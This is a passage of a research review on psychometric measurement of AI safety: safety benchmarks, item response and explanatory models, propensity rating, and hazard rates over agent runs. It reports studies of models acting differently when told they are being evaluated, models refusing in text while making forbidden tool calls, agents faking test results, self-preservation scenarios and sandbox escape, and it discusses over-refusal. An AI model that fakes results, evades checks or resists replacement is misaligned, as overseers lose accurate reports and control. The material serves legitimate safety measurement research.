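OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a language model scores well by answering them. Safety estimates on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which contain harmful requests, have a correlation of 0.89 with each other but between −0.67 and −0.77 with estimates on OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Refusing more of everything would raise a model's scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench even if it were no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

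A plain average of the three benchmarks hides this trade-off and is hard to estimate. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues predicted the average from 25 adaptively chosen items, the predicted ranking correlated at 0.79 with the true one. The correlation rose to 0.96 after they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that all three benchmarks measured strictness. Even a good measure of strictness does not show how much strictness is best. The two-sided propensity model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues can represent a task that goes wrong with either too much or too little caution, but a 2PL curve cannot, because it only rises or only falls.

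Truthfulness is almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01 between the factors, while contextual harm correlates with strictness at 0.65. The factor names are loose, since Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests but is in the same group as TruthfulQA. Each scoring method appears in only one group (see the last column of the table), so part of the separation may come from the scorers rather than the language models.

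The number of factors is also uncertain. One version of the usual test gives two instead of three. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted all the items at once, without first reducing each benchmark to one trait, adding a second dimension improved predictions for unseen language models about twice as much as adding a third. They conclude that the finding of at least two traits is robust.

### Unstable fits and inconsistent responders

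A 2PL for the 296 HarmBench items in this study has 592 item parameters, which must be estimated from at most 192 language models. Tests for people usually have thousands of test-takers. With so few respondents, it can happen by chance that every language model above some $\theta$ responds safely to an item and every one below it responds unsafely. The fit then keeps improving as the item's discrimination increases, so the discrimination estimate grows without limit.

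Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem by splitting the language models into two halves and fitting each half separately. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked the same items in the other. The items kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

The fix is to add priors, which are assumptions that make extreme parameter values improbable unless the data strongly support them. With a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on each item's intercept, the items that looked best still kept only 68% of their apparent value on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. In a study with 20 agents, the priors would influence the estimates much more, and a different choice of priors could change which tasks seem to separate safe agents from unsafe ones.

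Researchers can also use a fitted 2PL to detect when a single $\theta$ describes a language model poorly. Suppose a particular language model has a 90% chance of responding safely to one item and a 20% chance on a harder one. The probability that it is safe on the easier item and unsafe on the harder one is 72%. The reverse pattern has the same total score but a probability of only 2%. Person-fit statistics add up how unexpected each response is over all the items.

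To test one of these statistics, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told language models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They set the threshold so that the statistic would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary language models. It detected 90% of runs in which the extra caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase switched the caution on. When the caution applied to every item, it detected only 35%, because a uniformly cautious language model looks like an ordinary one with a higher $\theta$. Comparing the new $\theta$ with an earlier estimate caught most of the rest. Each detection rate comes from only about 30 runs, and a language model trained to evade the check might be harder to catch than one prompted to be cautious.

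### One component across 37 behaviors

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of traits. They tested 24 language models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, including sycophancy, privacy protection, reward hacking and power seeking. Most of the scenarios put the language model under pressure. In one, a user wants help polishing a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. If the language model objects, the user points out that WeWork and Uber also lost money, then mentions having raised $2 million themselves.

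A judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5, and Petrova and Burden averaged the scores for each behavior. They then ran a principal component analysis rather than fitting a 2PL. This analysis finds the weighted sum of behavior scores that captures the most variation between language models. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second explained 7.8%. Nearly all the correlations between behaviors (95.3%) were positive, so a language model that did well on one behavior tended to do well on nearly all of them. Petrova and Burden compare the first component to the general factor in human intelligence.

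Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative loading on the component (−0.113). Petrova and Burden interpret this to mean that the best-behaved language models are less self-preserving. However, their rubric gives the top score for supporting a kill switch, so a negative loading would mean that the best-behaved models support it slightly less. With 24 models, a loading this close to zero is weak evidence for either interpretation.

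The component may not be a single trait. There were fewer language models than behaviors, and Petrova and Burden say the factor structure may not be stable. They also note that behaviors could rise together because developers apply similar training to all of them, and the component overlaps with general capability.

A single judge also scored everything, so a good overall impression of a language model could have raised all of its scores. Human raters agreed well with the judge on the scores (a correlation of 0.84 over 50 scenarios), but they rarely agreed on which of the listed failures had occurred (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is full agreement). The scores are therefore more trustworthy as an overall ranking than as measurements of 37 separate behaviors.

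### An audit of HarmBench

Even a single benchmark may measure more than one trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the scores of 81 language models on 398 HarmBench items from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Of these items, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 embed a harmful request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text.

They hid 20% of the responses, fitted models with different numbers of traits to the rest, and compared how well each model predicted the hidden ones. They measured this by log-loss, which is lower for better predictions. A model with three traits, one for each type of item, had a log-loss of 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best single-trait model. This means the typical probability given to the response that actually occurred rose from 72% to 77%. A model with seven traits, one for each subject area,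 did only slightly better than the three-trait model, with a log-loss of 0.255.

The ordinary 2PL with one trait had a log-loss of 0.470, probably because it was estimated poorly. It did worse than the Rasch model (0.330), which is the same formula with equal discrimination for all items. It also fitted the visible responses worse, even though a 2PL can reproduce any Rasch model by setting its discriminations equal. Using the 2PL result would therefore probably overstate the case against a single trait. The best single-trait model, which gives each item a minimum chance of a safe response, is the fairer comparison.

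Copyright accounts for much of the separation between traits. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the language model memorized it in training. When they removed the copyright items, separate traits for direct and contextual requests still predicted better than a single trait, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293).

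When language models were scored on a single trait, OpenAI and Anthropic models with equal estimated scores responded differently on 13 items. With separate traits for the three types, only one such item remained. This fits the view that the single score mixes different behaviors, but doesn't prove it. The comparison involved only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and the narrower traits were estimated from the same items they were used to check, so they could have hidden real differences between the developers.

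### Whether safety is one trait or several

The percentages from these studies are not directly comparable, because the share of variance that one factor explains depends on how noisy the scores are. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, showed this by simulating responses from a single trait. The first component explained 24% of the variance with one response per item and 73% with ten. Averaging about 24 scenarios per behavior therefore helped Petrova and Burden reach a high percentage. Noise is less likely to explain why one factor fit poorly in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, because each of their estimates of $\theta$ draws on at least 200 items.

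The choice of items probably matters most. Zhang and colleagues also tested real language models, using 315 harmful prompts in ten languages and collecting ten responses to each. They found one dominant factor, 7.37 times as large as the next. But all the prompts came from a benchmark of harmful requests, and the 61 "models" were 16 language models at various settings, so little in the data could have produced a second factor. On another benchmark the ratio was 3.31, barely above their threshold of 3, though noise may explain part of the drop because they collected those responses in a single pass. Likewise, the 37 behaviors in *Pressure Reveals Character* did not include over-refusal, which most clearly trades off against the other behaviors in the eight-benchmark study. Adding it would hardly have changed the 60.2%, but it could have revealed the trade-off.

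The first component is also larger when the sample includes both carefully trained and barely trained language models, because the gap between them shows up in every behavior. The same behaviors might be much less closely related among a few leading agents with similar training.

The studies also differ in their questions. Petrova and Burden asked whether one dimension dominates, while Stewart and colleagues asked whether adding dimensions improves prediction, and both answers can be yes. The traits for direct and contextual requests, for example, correlate at 0.785, so their first component explains 89% of their variance. That component is enough for a rough ranking of language models, but two models with the same overall score can still differ a great deal on one kind of request.

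This makes a single "safety propensity" a risky starting point for modeling misbehavior curves. There is evidence of a general tendency, but it is strongest where the items resemble each other or a single judge scores them all. A researcher who wants to predict how often agents fake test results should estimate a trait from tasks where faking is possible, and add refusals of harmful requests only if they improve the prediction. Alternatively, a model can give each agent several traits and let each task depend on them to different degrees, but this adds parameters and so requires data from more agents.

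### From prompts to agents

More fundamentally, these data cannot show whether longer tasks demand more safety, because nearly all of them are single responses to prompts and none of the tables includes task length. The scenarios in *Pressure Reveals Character* come closest, with several turns and simulated tools. But in many of them, a later turn happens only if the language model responded in a certain way to an earlier one. The number of turns therefore depends partly on behavior, as does the number of steps an agent takes.

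It is also doubtful that a trait estimated from prompts carries over to agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that it may not, because an agent receives different inputs, can take different actions and interacts with an environment. A test prompt might tell a language model that it is about to be replaced and ask whether it would copy itself. A real agent would have to notice the planned replacement in an email among lunch plans and fire-safety documents, and nobody would offer it copying as an option. They concede that their case is preliminary and that the question is empirical.

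Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five language models 384 harmful requests in plain chat and then again with tools available, for example to transfer money or open patient records. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost equally often in chat, 75% and 76% of the time, so a test of refusals would give them about the same trait score. With tools, Qwen made an unsafe call in 54% of cases and Llama in 29%. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools. The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so having tools may not explain the whole difference.

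Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls of the five models. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. A 2PL model fitted to these results would rate it the safest, mainly because it rarely called a tool.

The five language models are small or old, but *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found a similar problem in six stronger ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six sometimes refused in text but made the forbidden tool call in the same run. This happened 219 times even under a system prompt that told them to check whether each call was authorized. Changing the system prompt shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive language model and 57 for the most sensitive. An estimate of $\theta$ for an agent therefore describes the language model together with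 its instructions and tools, and each combination would need its own row in the table.

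## Placing task complexity and propensity on one scale

Item response models of safety tests give each item its own difficulty, which researchers can estimate only by running many language models on that item. An item response model of this kind can't predict how often an agent will misbehave on a new task. To predict that, researchers have to calculate the task's difficulty from properties they can measure beforehand, such as its length and the number of tools it needs. This also puts tasks and agents in the same units, log-odds, so researchers can compare the effect of a longer task with that of a less safe agent.

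### Difficulty as a sum of task features

Gerhard Fischer proposed a model of this kind, the linear logistic test model, in 1973. As Fischer explains in *The Linear Logistic Test Model*, it adds constraints to the Rasch model, the version of the 2PL in which all items have the same discrimination. Each item's difficulty has to equal a weighted sum of the item's features:

$$b_j = c + \sum_k q_{jk}\,\eta_k$$

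Here $q_{jk}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in item $j$, $\eta_k$ is what one unit of that feature adds to the difficulty, and $c$ is a constant. In *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model to Account for Learning*, the features are mental operations and $q_{jk}$ is the number of times item $j$ requires operation $k$, much like a count of required steps. De Boeck and Wilson turned the idea into a general framework in 2004. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) calls this tradition explanatory item response theory, because it explains item parameters by item properties instead of estimating each parameter freely.

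Most applications concern abilities such as reading, but Wilson and De Boeck's *Descriptive and explanatory item response models* applies the model to verbal aggression. It uses 316 people's answers to 24 questions about four situations, such as a bus failing to stop. Each question asks whether the person would curse, scold or shout, or would want to. The odds of an aggressive answer were 2.8 times higher when someone else was to blame, and about half as high for questions about doing it as for questions about wanting to. Cursing had 2.9 times the odds of scolding, which had 2.7 times the odds of shouting. Adding up the effects for wanting to scold when the bus doesn't stop gives a difficulty of −0.70, compared with −0.57 from the Rasch model, in which every question has its own difficulty.

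Wilson and De Boeck point out that a person's trait can also act as a threshold. An aggressive response then becomes more likely the further the pull of the situation exceeds the threshold. The same form suits misbehavior:

$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m} = b_j - \theta_i$$

In this formula, $m$ is the misbehavior rate, $b_j$ is the difficulty of task $j$ (how much safety it requires), and $\theta_i$ is how strongly agent $i$ resists misbehaving.

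The following example is invented. Suppose that the difficulty of a task is

$$b = -1 + 0.4\,\log_2(\text{minutes}) + 0.1\,(\text{tools})$$

and that an agent has $\theta = 5$. A 60-minute task with 5 tools has a difficulty of −1 + 2.36 + 0.5 = 1.86. The log-odds of misbehavior are 1.86 − 5 = −3.14, which is a rate of about 4%. A 960-minute task with 20 tools has a difficulty of 4.96, so the rate is about 49%.

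| Task length | 5 tools | 20 tools |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 4% | 16% |
| 960 minutes | 18% | 49% |

The extra length adds 1.6 to the log-odds in both columns, and the 15 extra tools add 1.5 in both rows. In percentage points, however, the tools add 12 on the short task and 31 on the long one. A larger percentage-point increase on long tasks therefore doesn't show that length and tools strengthen each other's effects.

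A common scale also lets us convert a difference in propensity into a difference in task length. A second agent with $\theta = 7$ is 2 units more resistant than the first. Each doubling of length adds 0.4 units of difficulty, so five doublings would cancel the difference. The second agent would misbehave on a 32-hour task as often as the first does on a one-hour task with the same number of tools.

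This approach also works better when misbehavior is rare. If 20 agents each attempt a task once, and each has a 4% chance of misbehaving, there is a 44% chance that none of them does. In that case, a model with a separate difficulty for each task can't estimate this task's difficulty, because the best-fitting value is minus infinity. A model based on features still can, because it estimates the effect of length from all the tasks together.

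### Differences between tasks with the same features

The formula assigns exactly the same difficulty to any two tasks with the same length and number of tools. Real items that share the same features rarely have exactly the same difficulty. In the verbal aggression data, the features reproduce the difficulties well, with a correlation of 0.94, but the model still fits significantly worse than one with 24 separate difficulties. *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model* (Baghaei and Hohensinn, 2017) reports that the standard test almost always rejects the strict model.

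The usual remedy is to add a residual, as in *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (2013):

$$b_j = c + \sum_k q_{jk}\,\eta_k + \varepsilon_j, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim N(0, \phi^2)$$

The residual $\varepsilon_j$ covers everything about a task that its features omit, such as an easily visible answer key. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 1 in the invented example. About two-thirds of 60-minute tasks with 5 tools would then have misbehavior rates between 1.6% and 11%. The average across all such tasks would be about 6% rather than 4%, because the riskier tasks raise the average more than the safer ones lower it.

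Leaving out the residual also makes the effects of the features look more certain than they are. Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, tested 570 people on puzzles that involved continuing a number series. Five features described the mental operations each puzzle required, such as noticing that two series alternate. These features explained 69% of the variance in difficulty across 49 puzzles. Without a residual, all five features had significant effects. With a residual, only four did, and the model fitted far better.

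A puzzle's peculiarities affect everyone who attempts it, so a hundred answers to one puzzle are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence about its features. Similarly, a thousand agent runs on ten tasks give a precise misbehavior rate for those tasks, but only ten data points on the effect of task length.

With few tasks, even meaningless features can seem to explain difficulty. Baghaei and Hohensinn replaced the features of two English tests, of 23 and 17 items, with random ones. Difficulties calculated from the random features still correlated with the real difficulties at 0.50 to 0.55 on average. The real features of the reading test reached 0.72, just short of beating 95% of the random sets. As a rough rule, $k$ random features explain $k/(n-1)$ of the variance across $n$ items, so five meaningless complexity metrics would explain about a quarter of the variance in difficulty across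 20 agent tasks.

Task features probably leave more of the variation unexplained for agent tasks than for test questions. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* cites a reading test in which features explained about 65% of the variance in difficulty, similar to the number puzzles. In LiveClawBench, the benchmark for personal assistants, the difficulty factors and subject area together explained only about 28% of the variation in success for the strongest models. If misbehavior is similar, task features could predict the average rate over many tasks fairly well but the rate on any one task only poorly.

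### Too much or too little of a tendency

In the models above, more resistance always means less misbehavior. The two-sided model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead describes success, which either too much or too little caution can prevent.

One of their examples is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless language model goes for the $500, and an overly cautious one takes the $10. With $\theta$ as risk aversion, the item has an ideal band, which runs from a lower limit of $b_l = -3$ to an upper limit of $b_u = 1$. The probability of a correct choice is

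$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a'(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

where the first factor is small for a language model below the lower limit and the second for one above the upper limit. The other two quantities depend on $r$, which is half the width of the band, and on the discrimination $a$:

$$a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1, \qquad A = \frac{1}{\sigma(a' r)^2}$$

Without these adjustments ($A = 1$ and $a' = a = 1$), the probability of success on this item would peak at only 78%, and the peak would be even lower for a narrower band. But a narrow band shouldn't make an item hard for an unbiased model. Suppose a language model has to choose between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with $101. A slight preference for red would make it choose wrongly, but a model with no color preference should always succeed. The factor $A$ therefore raises the peak to exactly 100%. The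 adjusted discrimination $a'$ makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability close to 50% at both limits.

For the $500 gamble with $a = 1$, the formula gives a success probability of 100% at $\theta = -1$, the middle of the band. It falls to 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 17% at 2. It falls equally fast on the reckless side, reaching 17% at −4.

If an excess of the trait never does harm, the upper limit goes to infinity. The second factor and $A$ then both become 1, $a'$ becomes $a$, and the two-sided model reduces to the ordinary 2PL, $\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))$.

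For agents, usually only one of the two kinds of failure is misbehavior. For example, a reckless agent misbehaves if it sends an email without the required approval, but an overly cautious one that leaves the email unsent usually does not. To model the misbehavior rate, a researcher could keep only the lower limit. The probability of falling below it is $\sigma(a(b_l - \theta))$, and with $a = 1$ the log-odds are $b_l - \theta$, as in the feature model. The researcher could then calculate $b_l$ from task length and tools, although Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did not try this.

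Longer tasks might also lower the upper limit, for example by requiring the agent to make more decisions on its own. A very cautious agent would then succeed less often on long tasks without misbehaving more often. A researcher who recorded only success and failure could not tell this agent from a reckless one.

### Demand levels rated by a language model

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had a language model rate the limits instead of calculating them from complexity metrics. They adapted a method from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), in which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, and used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each. One of the 18 is "volume", which is proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person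 would need. The system therefore already includes the metric behind the time horizon, but as a rating instead of a measurement.

The rubrics for propensities have seven levels, from −3 to +3, with 0 meaning unbiased. GPT-4.1 reads the rubric and an item, then works outward from 0, judging at each level whether a language model with that much bias would still choose the right option. In one item, a researcher can apply for a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400 or a 75.2% chance of $515. GPT-4.1 gave this item a band from −1 to +3, because a mildly risk-seeking model (−1) would still take the guaranteed $500, as would a risk-averse model at any positive level, but a strongly risk-seeking model would gamble.

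*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities and 8,376 items. The new propensities include need for power, conformity and Machiavellianism, which are closer to misbehavior than most of the original four. GPT-4o wrote each item to have a particular band, and GPT-5.1 then rated the item's band without being given the intended one. Both limits of the rated band matched the intended limits in 30.5% of the items, and both were within one level in 83.2%.

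Agreement was worst for bands that end at 0, where only about 8% matched exactly. These items are meant to detect even a mild bias, so they would be the most useful for telling well-trained agents apart. An error of one level can also matter a lot. If one level equals one unit of log-odds, rating the 60-minute task in the invented example one level too high would raise its predicted misbehavior rate from 4% to 11%.

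Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same rubrics to produce the items and to rate them, so there is no independent right answer. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found that the text of a question alone gives only limited information about how difficult examinees find it. The study therefore gives the language model the measured difficulties while the model develops the rubric. For misbehavior, the equivalent would be to develop the rubric from tasks whose misbehavior rates are known.

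### Results on held-out questions

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. They tested each with about 350 multiple-choice items easy enough that a wrong answer should reflect bias rather than inability. Twelve language models answered the items under system prompts that asked for seven levels of bias, and once more without such a prompt.

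The estimates of $\theta$ mostly followed the prompts. GPT-4o's estimated risk aversion went from −2.16 under the most risk-seeking prompt to 2.37 under the most risk-averse one. The correlation between prompted and estimated levels reached at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of language model and propensity, but for introversion, only four of the 12 language models did. This is a fairly easy test, because the prompts and the rubrics define the levels in similar terms. For instance, the prompt for strong risk aversion includes a rule that very large stakes override the preference, and the rubric for cooperativeness defines a strong bias in the same way.

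The next experiment used 360 other questions, which the researchers hadn't written to measure a propensity. Each question came with a passage of text, and half of the passages did not contain the answer. A classifier predicted which questions a language model would get right, at first from the 18 capability demands alone. Its average AUROC was 0.67 to 0.69, depending on how overconfident the prompt told the language model to be. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. Adding the rated band for ultracrepidarianism to the classifier's inputs raised the average AUROC by slightly less than 0.02.

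Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then used 12 language models and six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams. When the classifier had trained on questions from all six benchmarks, adding ratings for three of the propensities barely changed its AUROC (+0.0015). When it had to predict results on a benchmark it had not trained on, the ratings raised AUROC by 0.019, a small but statistically significant improvement, and 10 of the 12 language models showed a gain. This second result is more relevant to predicting behavior on unseen tasks.

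The width of the band also helped prediction. Replacing each band with its midpoint lowered AUROC by about 0.008 on the unseen benchmarks. One reason may be that items for which the propensity is irrelevant and items that require perfect neutrality both have a midpoint of 0.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues conclude that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behavior on held-out tasks. These experiments show only that ratings of the questions, which were the classifier's inputs, contain some information about which questions a language model will get wrong. The classifier didn't use the estimates of $\theta$, so the experiments don't test whether a $\theta$ estimated from one set of items, put into the two-sided formula, gives the right error rate on another set.

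The outcome measured was also whether an answer was right, not whether the model committed a violation. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks, but they leave this to future work, as do Romero and colleagues. Using these scores for agents would require assuming that a language model's answers about a described situation carry over to its actions when it has tools, an assumption Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call scaffold-generalization. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes items that test whether a language model keeps its commitments over several interactions. Such items would be closer to an agent's run than a question with three options is.

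### What a common scale requires

The invented example assumes that doubling task length adds 0.4 to the log-odds for every agent. If the increase differs between agents, their curves can cross. Suppose agent A has log-odds of $-5.5 + 0.4\log_2 t$ and agent B has $-7.5 + 0.8\log_2 t$, with $t$ in minutes.

| Agent | 4 minutes | 32 minutes | 1,024 minutes (17 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9% | 2.9% | 18% |
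| B | 0.3% | 2.9% | 62% |

B is safer on short tasks and much less safe on long ones, so no single value of $\theta$ can describe the difference between the two agents. Someone who tested only short tasks would pick the wrong agent for long work. We can fit a separate slope for each agent, but then the change in propensity equivalent to a given increase in length differs from agent to agent.

There are good reasons to expect slopes to differ between agents. METR's time-horizon model gives each agent its own slope for success. In C³-Bench, GPT-4.1 did better than Claude 3.7 on parallel tasks but worse on serial ones, so for success at least, the curves can cross. The five language models tested by Gupta and colleagues provide a rough check for unsafe actions. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost equally often in chat, but the log-odds of an unsafe call with tools were higher than the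 log-odds of an unrefused request in chat by about 1.3 for Qwen and only 0.3 for Llama. Not refusing a request is different from carrying it out, but the gap between the models is still hard to reconcile with an equal effect on every agent.

Researchers could check this assumption directly with a method that Loe and colleagues used on their puzzles. They estimated each puzzle's difficulty separately in different groups of people, and removed six of the 55 original puzzles because their difficulties differed significantly between groups. For agents, researchers could estimate each task's difficulty separately from the safer and less safe halves of the agents. On a common scale, the two sets of difficulties should agree, apart from a constant shift. If the long tasks are relatively harder for one half, length does not affect all agents equally.

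The scale also needs a fixed zero point, because the predictions depend only on the difference between $\theta$ and $b$. Wilson and De Boeck set the average person to 0. If two studies of agents each set their own average to 0, a $\theta$ of 1 would mean "safer than average" in both, but the averages could be far apart. Loe and colleagues put ten of the same puzzles in two versions of their test to avoid this problem. Studies of agents could also share a set of tasks, provided no agent has trained on them in the meantime.

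Rubrics solve this differently, because level 0 means unbiased no matter which other language models are in the study. But the zero depends on the rater. If a new rater placed every band one level higher, every estimate of $\theta$ would rise by one level although no agent had changed. The scale's unit can also shift. In the verbal aggression data, the estimated variance between people fell from 1.98 to 1.86 when features replaced the separate difficulties, even though the answers were the same.

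A common scale also requires data from many agents and many tasks. Estimating a separate difficulty and discrimination for every task requires the most agents, and even the largest psychometric analysis of safety tests so far, by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, included only 192 language models. The feature model has far fewer parameters, but fitting it still requires enough agents to show whether their slopes differ. It also requires some long tasks with few tools and some short tasks with many, to separate the effect of task length from the effect of the number of tools.

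Finally, the model needs a second dimension for capability. A simple version is

$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m} = b_j - \theta_i + \lambda\,(c_j - \kappa_i),$$

where $c_j$ is the capability that task $j$ requires, $\kappa_i$ is the agent's capability and $\lambda$ is how much a shortfall increases misbehavior. An agent that fakes results when it gets stuck has a positive $\lambda$. Suppose a new version of this agent is 2 units more capable but just as willing to fake results, and that $\lambda$ is 0.5. A model without the last term would estimate its resistance as 1 unit higher and wrongly credit the agent with better behavior. For misbehavior that takes skill, such as breaking out of a sandbox, $\lambda$ could be negative, and the more capable version would look less safe than its propensity alone would make it. To estimate $\kappa$ separately, a researcher could use tasks on which cheating is impossible.

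None of the models described so far meets all four conditions for agent misbehavior. The time-horizon model has a natural unit, human minutes, but it measures only success. The 2PL studies of safety tests cover the most language models and have checked how many traits there are, but they used prompts and had no measure of task length. The two-sided model has a zero that doesn't depend on the group of language models tested, and its classifier combines propensity with capability. But Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested it on questions with right and wrong answers, and its formula has no term for capability. Researchers have checked only one of the four conditions, the equal effect of complexity, on unsafe actions by agents. They checked it only roughly, and the few results available count against it.

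## How risk accumulates over the steps of a run

Longer runs give an agent more chances to misbehave, which alone would make misbehavior rates rise with length. To tell whether anything else contributes, a researcher needs to know how steep a rise the extra chances would produce by themselves. That depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that the first error or violation comes at the next step, given none so far. Nearly all research on hazard rates in agents has measured task errors, and only some of it carries over to misbehavior.

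### A constant risk at every step

Suppose an agent has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of an error at every step, regardless of what happened before. Its chance of getting through a run of $n$ steps without an error is then

$$P(\text{clean run}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5\%$, the chance of at least one error is 4.9% in a run of 10 steps, 39% in 100 steps and 99% in 1,000 steps.

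This law gives a baseline for $b$, the amount that each doubling of task length adds to the log-odds of misbehavior. While misbehavior is rare, a constant risk per step roughly doubles the odds each time the length doubles, which adds about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the log-odds. At higher misbehavior rates, each doubling adds more. The earlier example curve, with $b = 0.5$, rose tenfold, from 2% on 15-minute tasks to 20% on eight-hour tasks. That is still a slower rise than constant risk predicts, because a constant risk per minute that produced 2% on the short tasks would produce 48% on the long ones.

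One possible reason for a slow rise is that some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of misbehavior per step and the other half carry none. The average risk at the first step is 0.5%, the same as if every task carried a 0.5% risk. But as runs get longer, the share with misbehavior levels off at 50% instead of approaching 100%.

| Steps | Every task at 0.5% | Half at 1%, half at 0% |
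|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 39% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

Someone who tested only 10-step runs could hardly tell these two cases apart. In the mixed case, the hazard rate also appears to fall during a run, even though the risk of each task stays the same. After 100 steps, most of the risky tasks have produced an error, so 73% of the runs that are still clean belong to the risk-free tasks, and the average hazard has dropped to 0.27%. Some tasks are riskier than others of the same length, and the data don't show which. Statisticians call this hidden difference frailty.

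### Half-lives and falling hazards

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-risk law to METR's results on task success, measuring task length in the minutes a person would need rather than in steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes, its success rate decays exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

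Under the law, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth of it. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes for the 80% horizon and 59 minutes for the 50% horizon, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord suggested that a long task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from a mistake. People did better on long tasks than the law predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

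Gus Hamilton then fitted the same data with Weibull curves, which allow the hazard to change:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$, $s$ is the scale parameter, and $k$ is the shape parameter. The hazard is constant when $k = 1$, falls as the task goes on when $k < 1$, and rises when $k > 1$. Hamilton estimated $k$ to be below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard.

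The difference is large away from the 50% point. These are the success rates for three agents that all have a time horizon of one hour:

| Task length | $k = 1$ | $k = 0.6$ | $k = 0.37$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A lower $k$ means more failures on short tasks and fewer on long ones. The 99% horizon would be 52 seconds with $k = 1$ but 3 seconds with $k = 0.6$. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord notes that its 99% horizon is about 20 times longer.

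This uncertainty matters more for misbehavior than for success. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of its runs is at the 99% point of its curve, where equally good fits differ by a factor of 20. So a researcher who measured misbehavior only on tasks where it is common could not use the fitted curve to find the task length at which it becomes rare.

### What a curve across tasks can show

If hazards really fell within tasks, an agent that had worked for an hour without a violation would be safer in the next hour than it was in the first. But frailty can produce the same falling hazard curve, as the mixture of risky and risk-free tasks shows. Ord warned of this in a 2025 footnote. In November 2026, Ruiqi Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* how little can be inferred from the curve about hazards within tasks.

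METR's success curve can also be written as

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^\beta},$$

where $h$ is again the time horizon and $\beta$ the steepness. Zhao supposes that each task has its own frailty $Z$, which multiplies its hazard, so that the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$. In this formula, $k$ describes the hazard within a task. Averaging over all values of $Z$ gives the curve across tasks, which is what a researcher observes.

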